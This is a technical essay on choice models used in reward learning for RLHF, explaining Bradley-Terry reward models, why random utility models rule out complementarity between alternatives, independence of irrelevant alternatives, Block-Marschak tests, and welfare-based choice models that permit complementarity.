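# Complementarity in models of human preference used for reward learning

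## Choice models, reward models and the meanings of complementarity

Reward learning methods infer what people want from their choices, so that developers can train an AI system to act on it. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which did much to turn text-predicting language models into chat assistants. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. A reward model is a learned function that gives each response a single number, which is higher for responses that people would probably prefer.

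People's choices do not reveal those numbers directly. Someone who picks one answer over another may like it far more or only slightly more, or may have clicked carelessly. To infer the numbers from choices, a developer needs an assumption about how preferences produce choices. Economists and transport planners developed such assumptions long before chat assistants, and RLHF borrowed one of the simplest. Under the usual assumptions, improving one option while leaving the others unchanged cannot increase any other option's share of choices. Complementarity is the opposite pattern, in which improving one option makes people more likely to choose another. The word has other meanings, some of which are compatible with the restriction.

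### From utilities to choice probabilities

A person picks exactly one alternative from a menu, the set of alternatives they see together. In reward learning, an alternative is usually a whole response or a whole trajectory (the full sequence of actions an agent took). Each alternative has a utility, a number for how good it is to the chooser. A choice model is a rule that turns the utilities of everything in the menu into a probability of choosing each alternative. *On substitutability and complementarity in discrete choice models* (Feng, Li and Wang, 2018) uses this definition. The probabilities sum to one, so when one alternative's probability rises, the combined probability of the others must fall.

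Most such models are random utility models. Each alternative has a fixed utility plus a random term, and the person picks whichever alternative has the highest total. The random term covers what the modeller does not know about a particular person, or the ways in which people in a population differ. Its distribution does not depend on the fixed utilities. If the random terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail), the probabilities take a simple form, which economists call multinomial logit and machine-learning researchers call softmax:

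$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_k e^{u_k}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the utility of alternative $i$, and the sum runs over every alternative in the menu. Feng and colleagues also divide each utility by a scale parameter that sets how noisy the choices are. It can be set to one here without loss of generality.

Suppose a user asks why a program crashes and sees three responses, A, B and C, with utilities 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these utilities are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the choice probabilities. Now suppose someone rewrites B so that its utility rises to 2.

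| Response | Utility before | Probability before | Utility after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 66.5% | 2 | 46.8% |
| B | 1 | 24.5% | 2 | 46.8% |
| C | 0 | 9.0% | 0 | 6.3% |

B gains about 22 percentage points, nearly 20 of them from A and the rest from C. Both A and C keep about 70% of the share they had, so A remains 7.39 times as likely as C. Under the softmax rule, improving one alternative always takes share from all the others in proportion to what they had.

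### How developers fit a reward model

A standard training example for a reward model consists of a prompt, two responses and a label recording which response a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The person prefers GPT-4's answer, and the label records only that preference.

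To learn from it, the developer assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which is the softmax rule for a menu of two. If the responses have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The second form comes from dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_1}$. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Two options with equal rewards are each chosen half the time, and an option whose reward is one unit higher is chosen 73% of the time.

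The rewards come from a neural network. Developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its final output layer with a small head that produces one number. The network takes the prompt and one response as input and outputs that response's reward, then does the same for the other response. Neither reward depends on the other response, and the two are combined only when one is subtracted from the other.

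Fitting means adjusting the network until the labels people gave become as probable as possible. For a chosen response with reward $r_c$ and a rejected one with reward $r_r$, the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the label:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

The developer averages this loss over the dataset and minimises it. Suppose the network scores the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5, and the person preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The network gave that label a probability of 73%, so the loss is 0.31. Had the person preferred the Zuma answer, the loss would have been 1.31. The correction is proportional to the probability the network gave to the label the person didn't give, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. The same loss extends to larger menus. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) writes it as the negative log of the softmax probability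 of the chosen response, with any number of responses in the sum.

Only the difference between the two responses' rewards enters the loss. Rewards of 1.5 and 0.5 fit the data as well as rewards of 101.5 and 100.5, and the added constant can vary from prompt to prompt because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. In statistical terms, only reward differences are identified, so no number of pairwise labels could determine the absolute level. Liu and colleagues show the same thing for a reward that is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response. Fitting it amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features, and any weight that shifts both responses' rewards equally drops out. In practice, one either fixes a level by convention or interprets the rewards only as comparisons.

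Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation that often works well. In *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford course slides, Truong lists what discrete choice models assume, namely a utility function that determines choices, a parametric form for utility and noise, and a finite set of explicit alternatives. Truong also gives the standard complaint that real choices often depend on context, and the partial reply that a modeller can always add more context to the model. That context includes the other responses in the menu, but the usual architecture for a reward model that reads one response at a time has no input for them.

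### Three things that go by the name of complementarity

Complementarity has no agreed definition for data on choices. The classical definition in consumer theory depends on prices and incomes, which are often unavailable and which annotators comparing chatbot answers do not face. In *Stochastic Complementarity*, Manzini, Mariotti and Ülkü (2019) looked for a definition that needs only observed choices and does not assume that choosers are rational. They found that reasonable requirements for such a definition conflict with one another. Keeping separate names for the different ideas is therefore safer.

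Choice complementarity is the meaning most directly relevant to reward learning. Two alternatives are complementary when raising the utility of one, with the other utilities fixed, raises the probability that people choose the other. Feng and colleagues define this locally, so two alternatives can be complementary at some levels of utility and competing at others. No alternative can be complementary to all its rivals, since the probabilities must sum to one. Two alternatives are substitutes when raising the utility of one never raises the probability of the other. *A perturbed utility route choice model* (2021), a paper on how travellers choose among roads, uses "complementarity" in the same sense and notes that random utility models always make alternatives substitutes.

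In Feng and colleagues' everyday example, customers choose among two Canon cameras and a Sony based on review scores. When the first Canon gets a favourable review, some customers who would have bought the second Canon switch to the first, but others think better of the brand, which helps the second Canon. If the brand effect is stronger, a better score for one Canon increases sales of the other, and the Sony loses sales.

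In this example, "utility" means the review score, and the second Canon's score has not changed. If utility meant how much the customer values the camera, all things considered, we would say that the review had raised two utilities at once, and there would be no choice complementarity to explain. Feng and colleagues agree that pure substitution is plausible when utility is the consumer's own valuation, and they consider complementarity most useful when utility has a looser meaning.

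In reward learning the looser meaning is hard to avoid, because the reward depends only on the prompt and the response itself. For example, a user might ask which database to choose and get three responses. A long one and a brief one recommend the same product, and the third recommends a rival. If a rewrite makes the argument in the long response convincing, annotators who now accept that argument might pick the brief response more often and the third less often. The text of the brief response is unchanged, so a reward model that scores it separately must give it the same score as before.

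The second pattern concerns regularity, the property that adding an alternative never raises the choice probability of one already on the menu. Regularity fails in what consumer researchers call the attraction effect, where adding an option that is similar but inferior to an existing one makes people more likely to choose the existing one. For AI responses, suppose annotators choose between a terse summary and a thorough one, and a third is added that is as long as the thorough one but misses two of its points. If more annotators now choose the thorough summary, regularity has failed. *Decision Forest* (2019), a paper on modelling irrational choice, measures effects of this kind in shopping data by the relative change in one product's choice probability when another joins the assortment. The sign of that change can depend on which other products are available.

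A failure of regularity is choice complementarity in disguise, at least in models that map utilities to probabilities. Feng and colleagues point out that introducing a product amounts to raising its utility from minus infinity to some finite value. In the softmax rule this is easy to see: an alternative with utility minus infinity contributes $e^{-\infty} = 0$ to the sum, exactly as if it were absent. More generally, let A and B be in the menu and let C join with utility $u_C$. If the probabilities vary smoothly, the total effect on A is the sum of many small ones:

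$$P(A \mid A,B,C) - P(A \mid A,B) = \int_{-\infty}^{u_C} \frac{\partial P(A)}{\partial u}\, du$$

Here $u$ is C's utility as it rises, with the utilities of A and B held fixed. If A's probability rises overall, the integrand must be positive at some value of $u$, and C is complementary to A there. So a model that excludes choice complementarity everywhere also excludes failures of regularity. The converse does not follow, because A's probability might fall from 50% to 30% as C's utility rises from minus infinity to zero, then recover to 35% as it rises further. A and C would be complementary over the second range, but A's probability would still be lower than before C was added.

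This argument holds only if the model treats an infinitely bad alternative as absent. People may not treat it that way, because seeing an option they would never choose may still make another option look better.

Bundle complementarity is the third meaning, and the closest to everyday speech. Two items are complements in this sense when they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Newspapers are much studied because people read several. Pires et al. (2025), in *Patterns of substitution among newspapers in Norway*, let each consumer choose any combination of titles and groups of titles, and give every pair a synergy term that is positive when the two add to each other's value and negative when they detract from it. Gentzkow (2006), in *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarities*, studied print and online papers in Washington DC and observed that earlier demand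 models had ruled out complementarity by assumption. The two formats look like strong complements in his raw data, but this could be because people who are keen on news tend to read both, whether or not either format makes the other more useful.

In an AI response, a function and its test can be complements of this kind, because the test is of little use without the function and makes the function easier to trust.

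Bundle complementarity does not require one alternative to make another more likely to be chosen. A reader who can take the print edition, the online edition, both or neither has four alternatives. Improving the online edition raises the utilities of "online only" and "both". Total print readership can then rise because more people choose "both", even if fewer choose "print only". An ordinary random utility model can produce this pattern. *Testing and Identifying Substitution and Complementarity Patterns* (2023) proves a version of this for two goods. If the extra utility from having both is positive, a rise in the price of one cannot increase the share of people who buy the other, alone or in the bundle. Similarly, in reward learning, a single response contains both the function and its test, and a reward model can include their joint value in that response's score.

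### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

People often confuse all of this with a better-known property of the softmax rule, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). IIA requires the ratio of any two alternatives' choice probabilities to stay the same whatever else is in the menu. The softmax rule satisfies it because the sum in the denominator cancels, leaving $P(i)/P(j) = e^{u_i - u_j}$. *Discussion of modeling assumptions*, part of a set of notes on transport modelling, repeats the traditional counterexample, in which a traveller can go by car or by blue bus, and then also by a red bus identical to the blue one.

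Xu and colleagues give a version for text, in which people choose among guesses at their favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half of people prefer dogs, and the other half prefer cats and don't care which word is used for them. When only "dog" and "cat" are offered, each gets half the choices. Adding "feline" under a softmax rule with equal utilities gives each message a third, so a synonym for "cat" lowers the predicted share for "dog". The sensible prediction is a half for "dog" and a quarter each for "cat" and "feline".

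In the sensible prediction, the ratio of "dog" to "cat" rises from 1 to 2, so IIA fails. Regularity still holds, because adding the new message leaves the probability of "dog" unchanged and halves that of "cat". In fact, Xu and colleagues generate these probabilities from a random utility model, a population in which everyone picks the message with the highest reward for their type. IIA can therefore fail without complementarity. But any failure of regularity is also a failure of IIA, because under IIA a new message multiplies every existing probability by the same factor, one minus its own probability, so none of them can rise.

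Violations of IIA can distort a reward model even without complementarity. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on queries about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, with concise responses from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. When annotators compared pairs and a large majority preferred GPT-4's responses, the reward model correctly ranked those responses higher. When each query had four responses, three of them from GPT-4, the model ranked GPT-3.5's higher despite a similar majority for GPT-4's. Vote-splitting alone can produce such a reversal. If 70% of people prefer the informative style and split evenly among three near-equivalent responses, each gets about 23% of the choices, while the single concise response gets 30%. A softmax fit to those shares gives the concise response a reward about 0.25 higher than each informative one, whereas a fit to pairs from the same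 population would make it 0.85 lower. A choice model that treated the three responses as near-duplicates would fix this without allowing any response to help another.

Complementarity requires more of a model than that, which raises four questions for reward learning. Do random utility models exclude choice complementarity for every noise distribution, or only in convenient cases such as the softmax rule? If they do exclude it, what must a choice model give up to allow it? Do reward models fitted to pairwise comparisons inherit the limit, given that such data cannot show the effect because one alternative in a menu of two can gain only at the other's expense? And what could people's judgments about three or more responses, or about whole sets of them, add to pairwise comparisons?

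## Why random utility models make alternatives substitutes

Under the softmax rule, improving one alternative lowers the probability of choosing each of the others. This restriction is much older than the softmax formula and applies much more broadly. It holds because a random utility model always selects the alternative with the highest realized utility, and it can be proved without calculus.

In a menu of $n$ alternatives, write $u_i$ for the fixed utility of alternative $i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ for its noise. The noise terms may correlate with one another in any way, as long as their joint distribution does not depend on the utilities. The probability of choosing $i$ is then

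$$P_i(u) = \Pr\big(u_i + \varepsilon_i \ge u_k + \varepsilon_k \ \text{ for every } k\big)$$

Here $u$ is the list of all the utilities. Economists usually assume their joint distribution is continuous, so exact ties have probability zero. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the model in 1927.

### The proof

One draw of the noise can represent one person on one occasion. The three responses about the crashing program have utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The table shows the effect of raising B's utility from 1 to 2 under four possible draws.

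| Noise for A, B, C | Totals before | Winner before | Totals after | Winner after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.1, −0.4 | 2.3, 1.1, −0.4 | A | 2.3, 2.1, −0.4 | A |
| −0.2, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.8, 1.5, 0.1 | A | 1.8, 2.5, 0.1 | B |
| −1.0, −0.6, 2.0 | 1.0, 0.4, 2.0 | C | 1.0, 1.4, 2.0 | C |
| −0.5, 1.2, 0.3 | 1.5, 2.2, 0.3 | B | 1.5, 3.2, 0.3 | B |

Only B's total rises, so if B already had the highest total, it still does. If A had the highest total, it still beats C because neither of their totals has changed, and only B can overtake it. The same is true if C had the highest total, so nobody switches between A and C.

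The same reasoning works for any menu. Suppose the utility of $j$ rises by some amount $h > 0$, and let $i$ be any other alternative. Every draw in which $i$ wins after the rise is a draw in which $i$ won before it. Averaging over draws gives

$$P_i(u + h e_j) \le P_i(u) \qquad \text{for } i \ne j$$

where $e_j$ is the list with a one in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. So no other alternative can gain, and all the alternatives are substitutes. Feng, Li and Wang (2017), in *Technical note—On the relation between several discrete choice models*, dispose of the proof in a sentence. The inequality they print runs the wrong way, but their explanation beneath it is correct.

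Regularity follows in the same way. When C is added to a menu of A and B, A is chosen only in draws where it beats both B and C. A would also have been chosen from the original menu in those draws, so adding C can lower the probability of choosing A but cannot raise it. This assumes that the noise for A and B has the same joint distribution whether or not C is on the menu.

Saito (2019), in *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models*, proves regularity with rankings instead of utilities. A draw of utilities affects choices only through the order in which it ranks the alternatives. For a finite set of alternatives, a random utility model therefore amounts to a probability distribution over rankings, and each person chooses the alternative they rank highest in the menu they see.

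### Models with correlated noise

The proof doesn't assume that the noise is independent, normally distributed or has any other particular feature, so it covers all the standard models that economists built to relax the softmax rule. *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models* (Feng, Li and Wang, 2015) lists several of them. Probit gives the noise terms a joint normal distribution. Mixed logit adds a correlated term to the Gumbel noise, which lets groups of people share a taste for some feature. Nested logit sorts the alternatives into nests and correlates the noise within each nest.

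Correlated noise does affect which alternatives lose share. In the earlier example of guessing a favourite pet, cat lovers don't care whether a message says "cat" or "feline", so a slight improvement to "feline" takes share only from "cat" and doesn't change the share for "dog". Correlation can reduce an alternative's loss to zero, but it can't turn the loss into a gain.

Nested logit is the least obvious case, because it looks as if it should allow complementarity. One can picture a customer choosing a camera brand first and a model second. A better Canon draws customers to the brand, and some of them might then buy the other Canon. Whether they can do so in sufficient numbers depends on each nest's dissimilarity parameter $\lambda$, which is lower when the noise within the nest is more correlated. Write $S_k$ for the sum of $e^{u_s/\lambda_k}$ over the alternatives $s$ in nest $k$. Feng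 and colleagues calculate how improving one member of nest $k$ affects another member. The effect has the same sign as

$$-S_k^{\lambda_k} + (\lambda_k - 1)\sum_{l \ne k} S_l^{\lambda_l}$$

The first term is always negative. When $\lambda_k$ is at most one, the second is zero or negative, so the other Canon's choice probability falls. Nested logit is consistent with a random utility model at all utilities if and only if every dissimilarity parameter is greater than zero and at most one. When $\lambda_k$ is above one, the second term is positive and the proof no longer applies.

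### The alternating-sign condition

Calculus gives a stronger version of the result, which Daniel McFadden worked out around 1980. It starts from expected maximum utility, the average total of whichever alternative wins:

$$w(u) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i\,(u_i + \varepsilon_i)\Big]$$

For independent standard Gumbel noise this is $\log \sum_i e^{u_i}$, plus a constant. If $u_i$ rises by a tiny amount, the maximum rises by the same amount in the draws where $i$ wins and stays put in all the others. So $w$ rises at a rate equal to the probability of choosing $i$, or $\partial w/\partial u_i = P_i$. Differentiating again, this time with respect to another alternative's utility, gives the effect of $j$ on $i$:

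$$\frac{\partial^2 w}{\partial u_i\,\partial u_j} = \frac{\partial P_i}{\partial u_j} \le 0 \qquad \text{for } i \ne j$$

This makes the alternatives substitutes. The order of differentiation doesn't matter when the derivatives are continuous, so $j$ affects $i$ as much as $i$ affects $j$. *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2002), a paper on how players learn in repeated games, derives this directly. People who switch after a tiny improvement are those for whom $i$ and $j$ were almost tied at the top, so the same people switch whichever of the two improves. Under the softmax rule, the effect is $-P_iP_j$. With A at 66.5% and B at 24.5%, raising either response's utility by 0.01 lowers the other's probability by about 0.16 percentage points. The paper also shows that raising one alternative's utility strictly lowers the probability of every other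 if every combination of noise values has positive density.

Higher derivatives obey restrictions too. Feng and colleagues state McFadden's full condition in their 2015 paper. For any set of distinct alternatives $i_1, \dots, i_k$,

$$(-1)^k \frac{\partial^k w}{\partial u_{i_1} \cdots \partial u_{i_k}} \le 0$$

The first derivatives are therefore positive or zero, the second cross-derivatives negative or zero, the third positive or zero, and so on. Some random utility model can produce the choice probabilities of a smooth function $w$ if and only if $w$ meets this sign condition, never falls when utilities rise, rises by $t$ when every utility rises by $t$, and is convex.

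The third-order condition limits how much A loses when B and C both improve. A loses every draw in which at least one of them overtakes it. Draws in which both overtake it count only once, so A's total loss is at most the sum of the losses that each improvement would cause alone.

### Substitutes that no random utility model can produce

A choice model can make every pair of alternatives substitutes and still break the third-order condition. Hofbauer and Sandholm give an example in which an agent chooses the probabilities $y_1, \dots, y_n$ directly, so as to maximise

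$$\sum_i y_i u_i + \sum_i \log y_i$$

The first sum is expected utility. The second tends to minus infinity as any probability approaches zero, so the agent gives every alternative a positive probability. In optimisation, minus the sum of logs is called a regulariser, a penalty that pulls the solution away from extremes. The optimal probabilities are $y_i = 1/(c - u_i)$, where $c$ is the number above all the utilities that makes the probabilities sum to one.

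Alternatives in this model are substitutes. If $u_j$ rises while $c$ stays the same, $y_j$ grows and the probabilities sum to more than one. So $c$ must rise, and a higher $c$ lowers the probability of every alternative except $j$. For distinct $i$, $j$ and $k$, however, the third-order term is

$$\frac{\partial^2 P_i}{\partial u_j\,\partial u_k} = \frac{2P_i^2P_j^2P_k^2}{\big(\sum_l P_l^2\big)^2}\left(P_i + P_j + P_k - \frac{\sum_l P_l^3}{\sum_l P_l^2}\right)$$

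In a random utility model, this expression must be nonnegative. The fraction inside the brackets is a weighted average of the choice probabilities, so it is less than one. With three alternatives, the other terms in the brackets sum to one and the condition holds. If there is a fourth alternative, its choice probability can be close to one, which leaves $i$, $j$ and $k$ with probabilities close to zero. The fraction is then close to one, the other terms are close to zero, and the expression is negative.

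A numerical case shows what goes wrong. Let D have utility 0 and let A, B and C each have utility −8.57. With a utility of minus infinity again standing for absence from the menu, the model predicts these shares for A:

| Menu | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|
| A, D | 10.33% |
| A, B, D | 10.18% |
| A, B, C, D | 10.00% |

Adding B lowers the probability of choosing A by 0.15 percentage points, and then adding C lowers it by a further 0.18. B and C are equally good and the model treats them alike, so adding C first would have lowered it by only 0.15 points. In a random utility model, any draw in which C displaces A when B is present is one in which C would also displace A if B were absent. Adding C second therefore can't lower A's probability by more than adding it first, so no noise distribution can produce even this tiny discrepancy.

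Hofbauer and Sandholm have another example that needs fewer alternatives. Suppose each alternative has a weight, which is an increasing positive function of its utility, and is chosen with probability proportional to that weight. Improving one alternative takes share from all the others, so they are substitutes. Yet the rule comes from a random utility model only if the function is exponential, which makes it the softmax rule with some noise level. This example matters less because the problem is only in the scale of utility. If each utility is redefined as the logarithm of the weight, the same choices fit the softmax rule exactly. No such redefinition makes the model with the log cost fit a random utility model, because the problem there is in the choice probabilities themselves.

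### Testing choices from several menus

This raises the possibility of testing for a random utility model without knowing any utilities. If an experimenter records how often people choose each alternative from each menu, the data either fit some distribution over rankings or they don't. The test uses quantities called Block-Marschak polynomials. For a menu $M$ and an alternative $x$ in it, the polynomial is

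$$K(M, x) = \sum_{N \supseteq M} (-1)^{|N \setminus M|}\, P(x \mid N)$$

The sum runs over every menu $N$ that contains $M$, and the sign flips with each extra alternative. Saito shows that under a random utility model, $K(M,x)$ is the probability that a person ranks $x$ above everything else in $M$ and below everything outside it. These quantities must therefore be non-negative, as Block and Marschak proved in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (1959). Jean-Claude Falmagne's *A representation theorem for finite random scale systems* (1978) proves the converse, that some random utility model fits the data if none of these quantities is negative.

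With three alternatives, the test is easy to do by hand. Suppose annotators choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 70% and B over C 65%. Suppose also that when offered all three, they choose A, B and C either 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, or 62%, 30% and 8%. Subtracting an alternative's share in the three-way choice from its share in a pair gives the probability of one ranking.

| Ranking, best first | Calculation | First results | Second results |
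|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | $P(A \mid AB) - P(A \mid ABC)$ | 10% | −2% |
| C, B, A | $P(B \mid AB) - P(B \mid ABC)$ | 10% | 10% |
| B, A, C | $P(A \mid AC) - P(A \mid ABC)$ | 20% | 8% |
| B, C, A | $P(C \mid AC) - P(C \mid ABC)$ | 10% | 22% |
| A, B, C | $P(B \mid BC) - P(B \mid ABC)$ | 35% | 35% |
| A, C, B | $P(C \mid BC) - P(C \mid ABC)$ | 15% | 27% |

The first column of results is a probability distribution over the six rankings, and it reproduces all the choice data. For instance, the two rankings that put A first add up to 50%, which is A's share when all three options are available. The second column also sums to 100%, but because adding C raised A's share from 60% to 62%, the share of people who rank C first, A second and B third would have to be −2%. No random utility model fits the second set of data, because a share can't be negative.

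Each row of the table checks one case of regularity. The remaining polynomials are the three-way shares, which can't be negative, and the probabilities that each alternative comes last, each of which is the sum of two rows. Regularity is therefore the entire test for three alternatives, but not for four. With four alternatives, the model with the log cost satisfies regularity, but its polynomial for the rankings that put B and C above A and A above D is negative, at −0.03 percentage points.

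The number of polynomials grows from 12 with three alternatives to 32 with four and 5,120 with ten, and McClellon observes that the full collection soon becomes hard to interpret. Falmagne's theorem also requires data from every menu, which few experiments collect. McFadden and Marcel Richter found a condition that works for any finite collection of menus, and *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) revisits its proof. For any list of choices, each an alternative from a menu, the sum of the observed probabilities must not exceed the largest number of those choices that a single ranking could produce. In the second set of results, no ranking picks B from the menu of A and B but A from the menu of all three, so the two probabilities can sum to at most 100%, but they sum to 102%. With real data, an excess that small could easily be sampling error, so an experimenter would also need a statistical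 test.

### Noise that responds to the utilities

The proof holds each draw of the noise fixed while one alternative improves, so it fails if the improvement changes the noise.

Suppose annotators skim three mediocre answers, A, B and C, and choose among them almost at random. When a better version replaces C, they decide the task deserves attention and read all three with care. Suppose A, B and C first have utilities 2, 1 and 0, which the softmax rule divides by a noise level of 4. Annotators then choose A 42% of the time. If C's utility rises to 0.5 and the noise level falls to 1, A's share rises to 63%, although its utility is the same and a rival has improved. A softmax rule fits each menu separately, but no single noise distribution fits both. Welfare-based choice models, explained in the next section, let the noise distribution depend on the utilities.

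The proof also assumes that each person picks exactly one alternative. When people may take several items, the result applies to whole combinations, and items in the same combination can still be complements. Other response formats require other tests. Jean-Paul Doignon showed in 2023 that in best-worst choice, where people name both the best and the worst alternative in a menu, the corresponding Block-Marschak inequalities are no longer sufficient once there are four or more alternatives. Colonius (2024), in *A technical note on finite best-worst random utility model representations*, addresses the four-alternative case.

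### When one review changes two utilities

The remaining premise is that the other utilities stay fixed, which is the premise that everyday examples of complementarity most often violate. In the camera example, a good review of one Canon (Canon-A) also makes buyers more likely to choose the other (Canon-B). If buyers treat the review as evidence about the brand, it raises the utility of both cameras, so the example doesn't contradict the theorem.

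Suppose a buyer thinks each Canon's value is the sum of a brand part and a part specific to that model. The buyer's uncertainty about each part has a variance of 1. A review reports Canon-A's value plus an error, also with a variance of 1. The parts and the error are independent and normally distributed. If the review is three points better than expected, the buyer should raise the estimate for Canon-A by 2 and for Canon-B by 1. Suppose also that utility is the buyer's estimate, that both Canons start at 0 and the Sony at 2, and that choices follow an ordinary softmax rule.

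| Camera | Utility before | Share before | Utility after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canon-A | 0 | 10.7% | 2 | 42.2% |
| Canon-B | 0 | 10.7% | 1 | 15.5% |
| Sony-C | 2 | 78.7% | 2 | 42.2% |

Canon-B's choice probability rises by nearly five percentage points. If the review had raised only Canon-A's utility, Canon-B's probability would have fallen to 6.3%. The rise in Canon-A's utility still reduces Canon-B's probability, as the theorem requires, but the rise in Canon-B's own utility more than makes up for it.

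Whether Canon-B gains overall depends on how popular Canon-A already is. Under the softmax rule, when both utilities rise slightly, Canon-B gains if the ratio of its rise to Canon-A's is greater than Canon-A's share of the choices that don't go to Canon-B. In the example, that share starts at 12% and Canon-B's utility rises half as much as Canon-A's, so Canon-B gains easily. If Canon-A instead started with 78.7% of the market, as the Sony does, that share would be 88% and Canon-B would lose.

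Feng and colleagues describe much the same pattern when they argue for models that allow complementarity. They say a few good reviews for one product of a little-known brand help the brand's other product compete with a famous rival, whereas further praise for a product that is already well reviewed mostly draws buyers away from the other one. A random utility model can also produce this pattern if reviews of one product are evidence about the other, so the pattern alone is weak evidence against random utility models.

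If "utility" means the review score, complementarity does hold between scores and sales, and a retailer who sees scores but not beliefs may need a model that can express it. The theorem still holds because the model adds noise to a different quantity, the model's utility, which for Canon-B depends on Canon-A's score as well as its own.

The two readings can also make different predictions. If the review works as evidence about the brand, it should help Canon-B even in a shop that doesn't stock Canon-A. With the numbers above, Canon-B's share against the Sony alone would rise from 12% to 27% among buyers who had read the review. If Canon-B benefits only from being offered alongside a well-reviewed Canon, removing Canon-A should remove the benefit. The predictions also differ if the review praises a lens that buyers know is unique to Canon-A. This gives buyers little reason to think better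 of Canon-B, so on the evidence reading Canon-B should lose sales, while a model that responds only to scores predicts the same gain as before.

Without checks of this kind, a modeller can appeal to evidence to explain any set of positive shares in a single menu, because a softmax rule can match them if the utilities are chosen afterwards. The claim that the other utilities changed becomes a real explanation when the revised utilities also predict choices from other menus.

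An AI system's responses can carry evidence about one another, just as reviews do. Suppose annotators are split between two scripts, A and B, and a third response contains a warning that B deletes the user's files. Some annotators will switch from B to A, so adding a response has raised A's share, which violates regularity. But those annotators now value B less, and would still value it less if they saw only A and B again. A random utility model fits their choices if it uses the values they hold after reading the warning, but not if the modeller insists that B's utility must stay the same because its text hasn't changed.

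## How welfare-based choice models allow complementarity

Random utility models exclude complementarity because they assume the noise stays the same when one alternative improves. A model without this assumption needs another rule linking utilities to choices, or it could fit anything. Welfare-based choice models take their rule from random utility models, in which the choice probabilities are the derivatives of expected maximum utility, $w$. Feng and colleagues noticed in 2015 that many other choice models also have a function like $w$. They proposed starting from that function and requiring it to have only a few sensible properties.

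### The choice welfare function

A choice welfare function $w$ takes the utilities of everything in the menu and returns one number for how well off people are when they choose from it. It must satisfy three conditions:

- Monotonicity: if some utilities rise and none falls, $w$ does not fall.
- Translation invariance: if every utility rises by $t$, $w$ rises by $t$.
- Convexity: $w$ at the average of two lists of utilities is at most the average of $w$ at those lists.

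Monotonicity means that better options never leave people worse off. Translation invariance means that if every option improves by the same amount, people are better off by that amount. They choose as before because choice depends on comparisons. Convexity reflects the benefit of being able to choose when the alternatives differ. For example, someone who always takes the better of two responses gets 2 when the utilities are 2 and 0, or 0 and 2, but only 1 at the average of these cases, where both utilities are 1.

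If $w$ is differentiable, the choice probabilities are its gradient, the list of its partial derivatives:

$$P_i(u) = \frac{\partial w}{\partial u_i}$$

Monotonicity ensures that none of the probabilities $P_i$ is negative. Translation invariance makes them sum to one, because raising every utility by a tiny amount $t$ changes $w$ by $t \sum_i P_i$, and that change must equal $t$. Convexity ensures that improving a response never makes people less likely to choose it, though the probabilities would be valid without it.

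McFadden's characterisation of random utility models has the same three conditions and also requires the cross-derivatives of $w$ to alternate in sign. Welfare-based models need not meet that requirement, so improving one alternative may raise or lower the probability of choosing another.

### A representative agent and a set of noise distributions

In their 2017 paper, Feng and colleagues proved that two older approaches lead to exactly the same class of models. One imagines a representative agent who chooses the probabilities $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the whole population, so as to maximise

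$$\sum_i y_i u_i - V(y)$$

The sum is average utility, and $V$ is a convex regulariser that usually rewards spreading the choices out. Hofbauer and Sandholm's model with the log cost has this form. Anderson, de Palma and Thisse showed in 1988 that the softmax rule also has this form, with $V(y) = \sum_i y_i \log y_i$.

The function $w(u)$ gives the highest value the agent can reach when the utilities are $u$. If $u_i$ rises slightly, $w$ rises at the rate $y_i$, because small adjustments to the probabilities have no first-order effect at an optimum. The agent's choice probabilities $y$ are therefore the gradient of $w$. $V$ can also be recovered from $w$, since $V(y)$ is the largest value of $\sum_i y_i u_i - w(u)$ over all $u$.

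The other approach keeps the noise but allows a set $\Theta$ of possible distributions for it. At each list of utilities, the model uses whichever distribution gives the highest expected maximum:

$$w(u) = \sup_{\theta \in \Theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\max_i\,(u_i + \varepsilon_i)\Big]$$

Here "sup" means the maximum, or the limit if no single distribution attains it. If the set contains one distribution, the model is a random utility model. If it contains several, the best one can change when an alternative improves, so the noise distribution depends on the utilities. Improving B can select a distribution that favours A over C, which can raise the probability of choosing A. The model must use the best case because the minimum of several convex functions need not be convex.

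Feng and colleagues' proof builds a suitable set of distributions for any $w$. For each list of utilities, it defines a distribution that picks one alternative at random, using the choice probabilities at those utilities, then adds a constant to that alternative's utility and minus infinity to the others. For the three responses about the crashing program, with utilities 2, 1 and 0, $w$ is 2.41 under the softmax rule and the constant is 0.83. If B's utility rises to 2 and the distribution stays the same, the expected maximum rises to 2.65. The distribution built for the new utilities gives 2.76, so the model uses that one instead.

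This device is unnecessary for the softmax rule, because independent Gumbel noise reproduces the softmax choice probabilities whatever the utilities are. No single noise distribution can do this for a model with complementarity.

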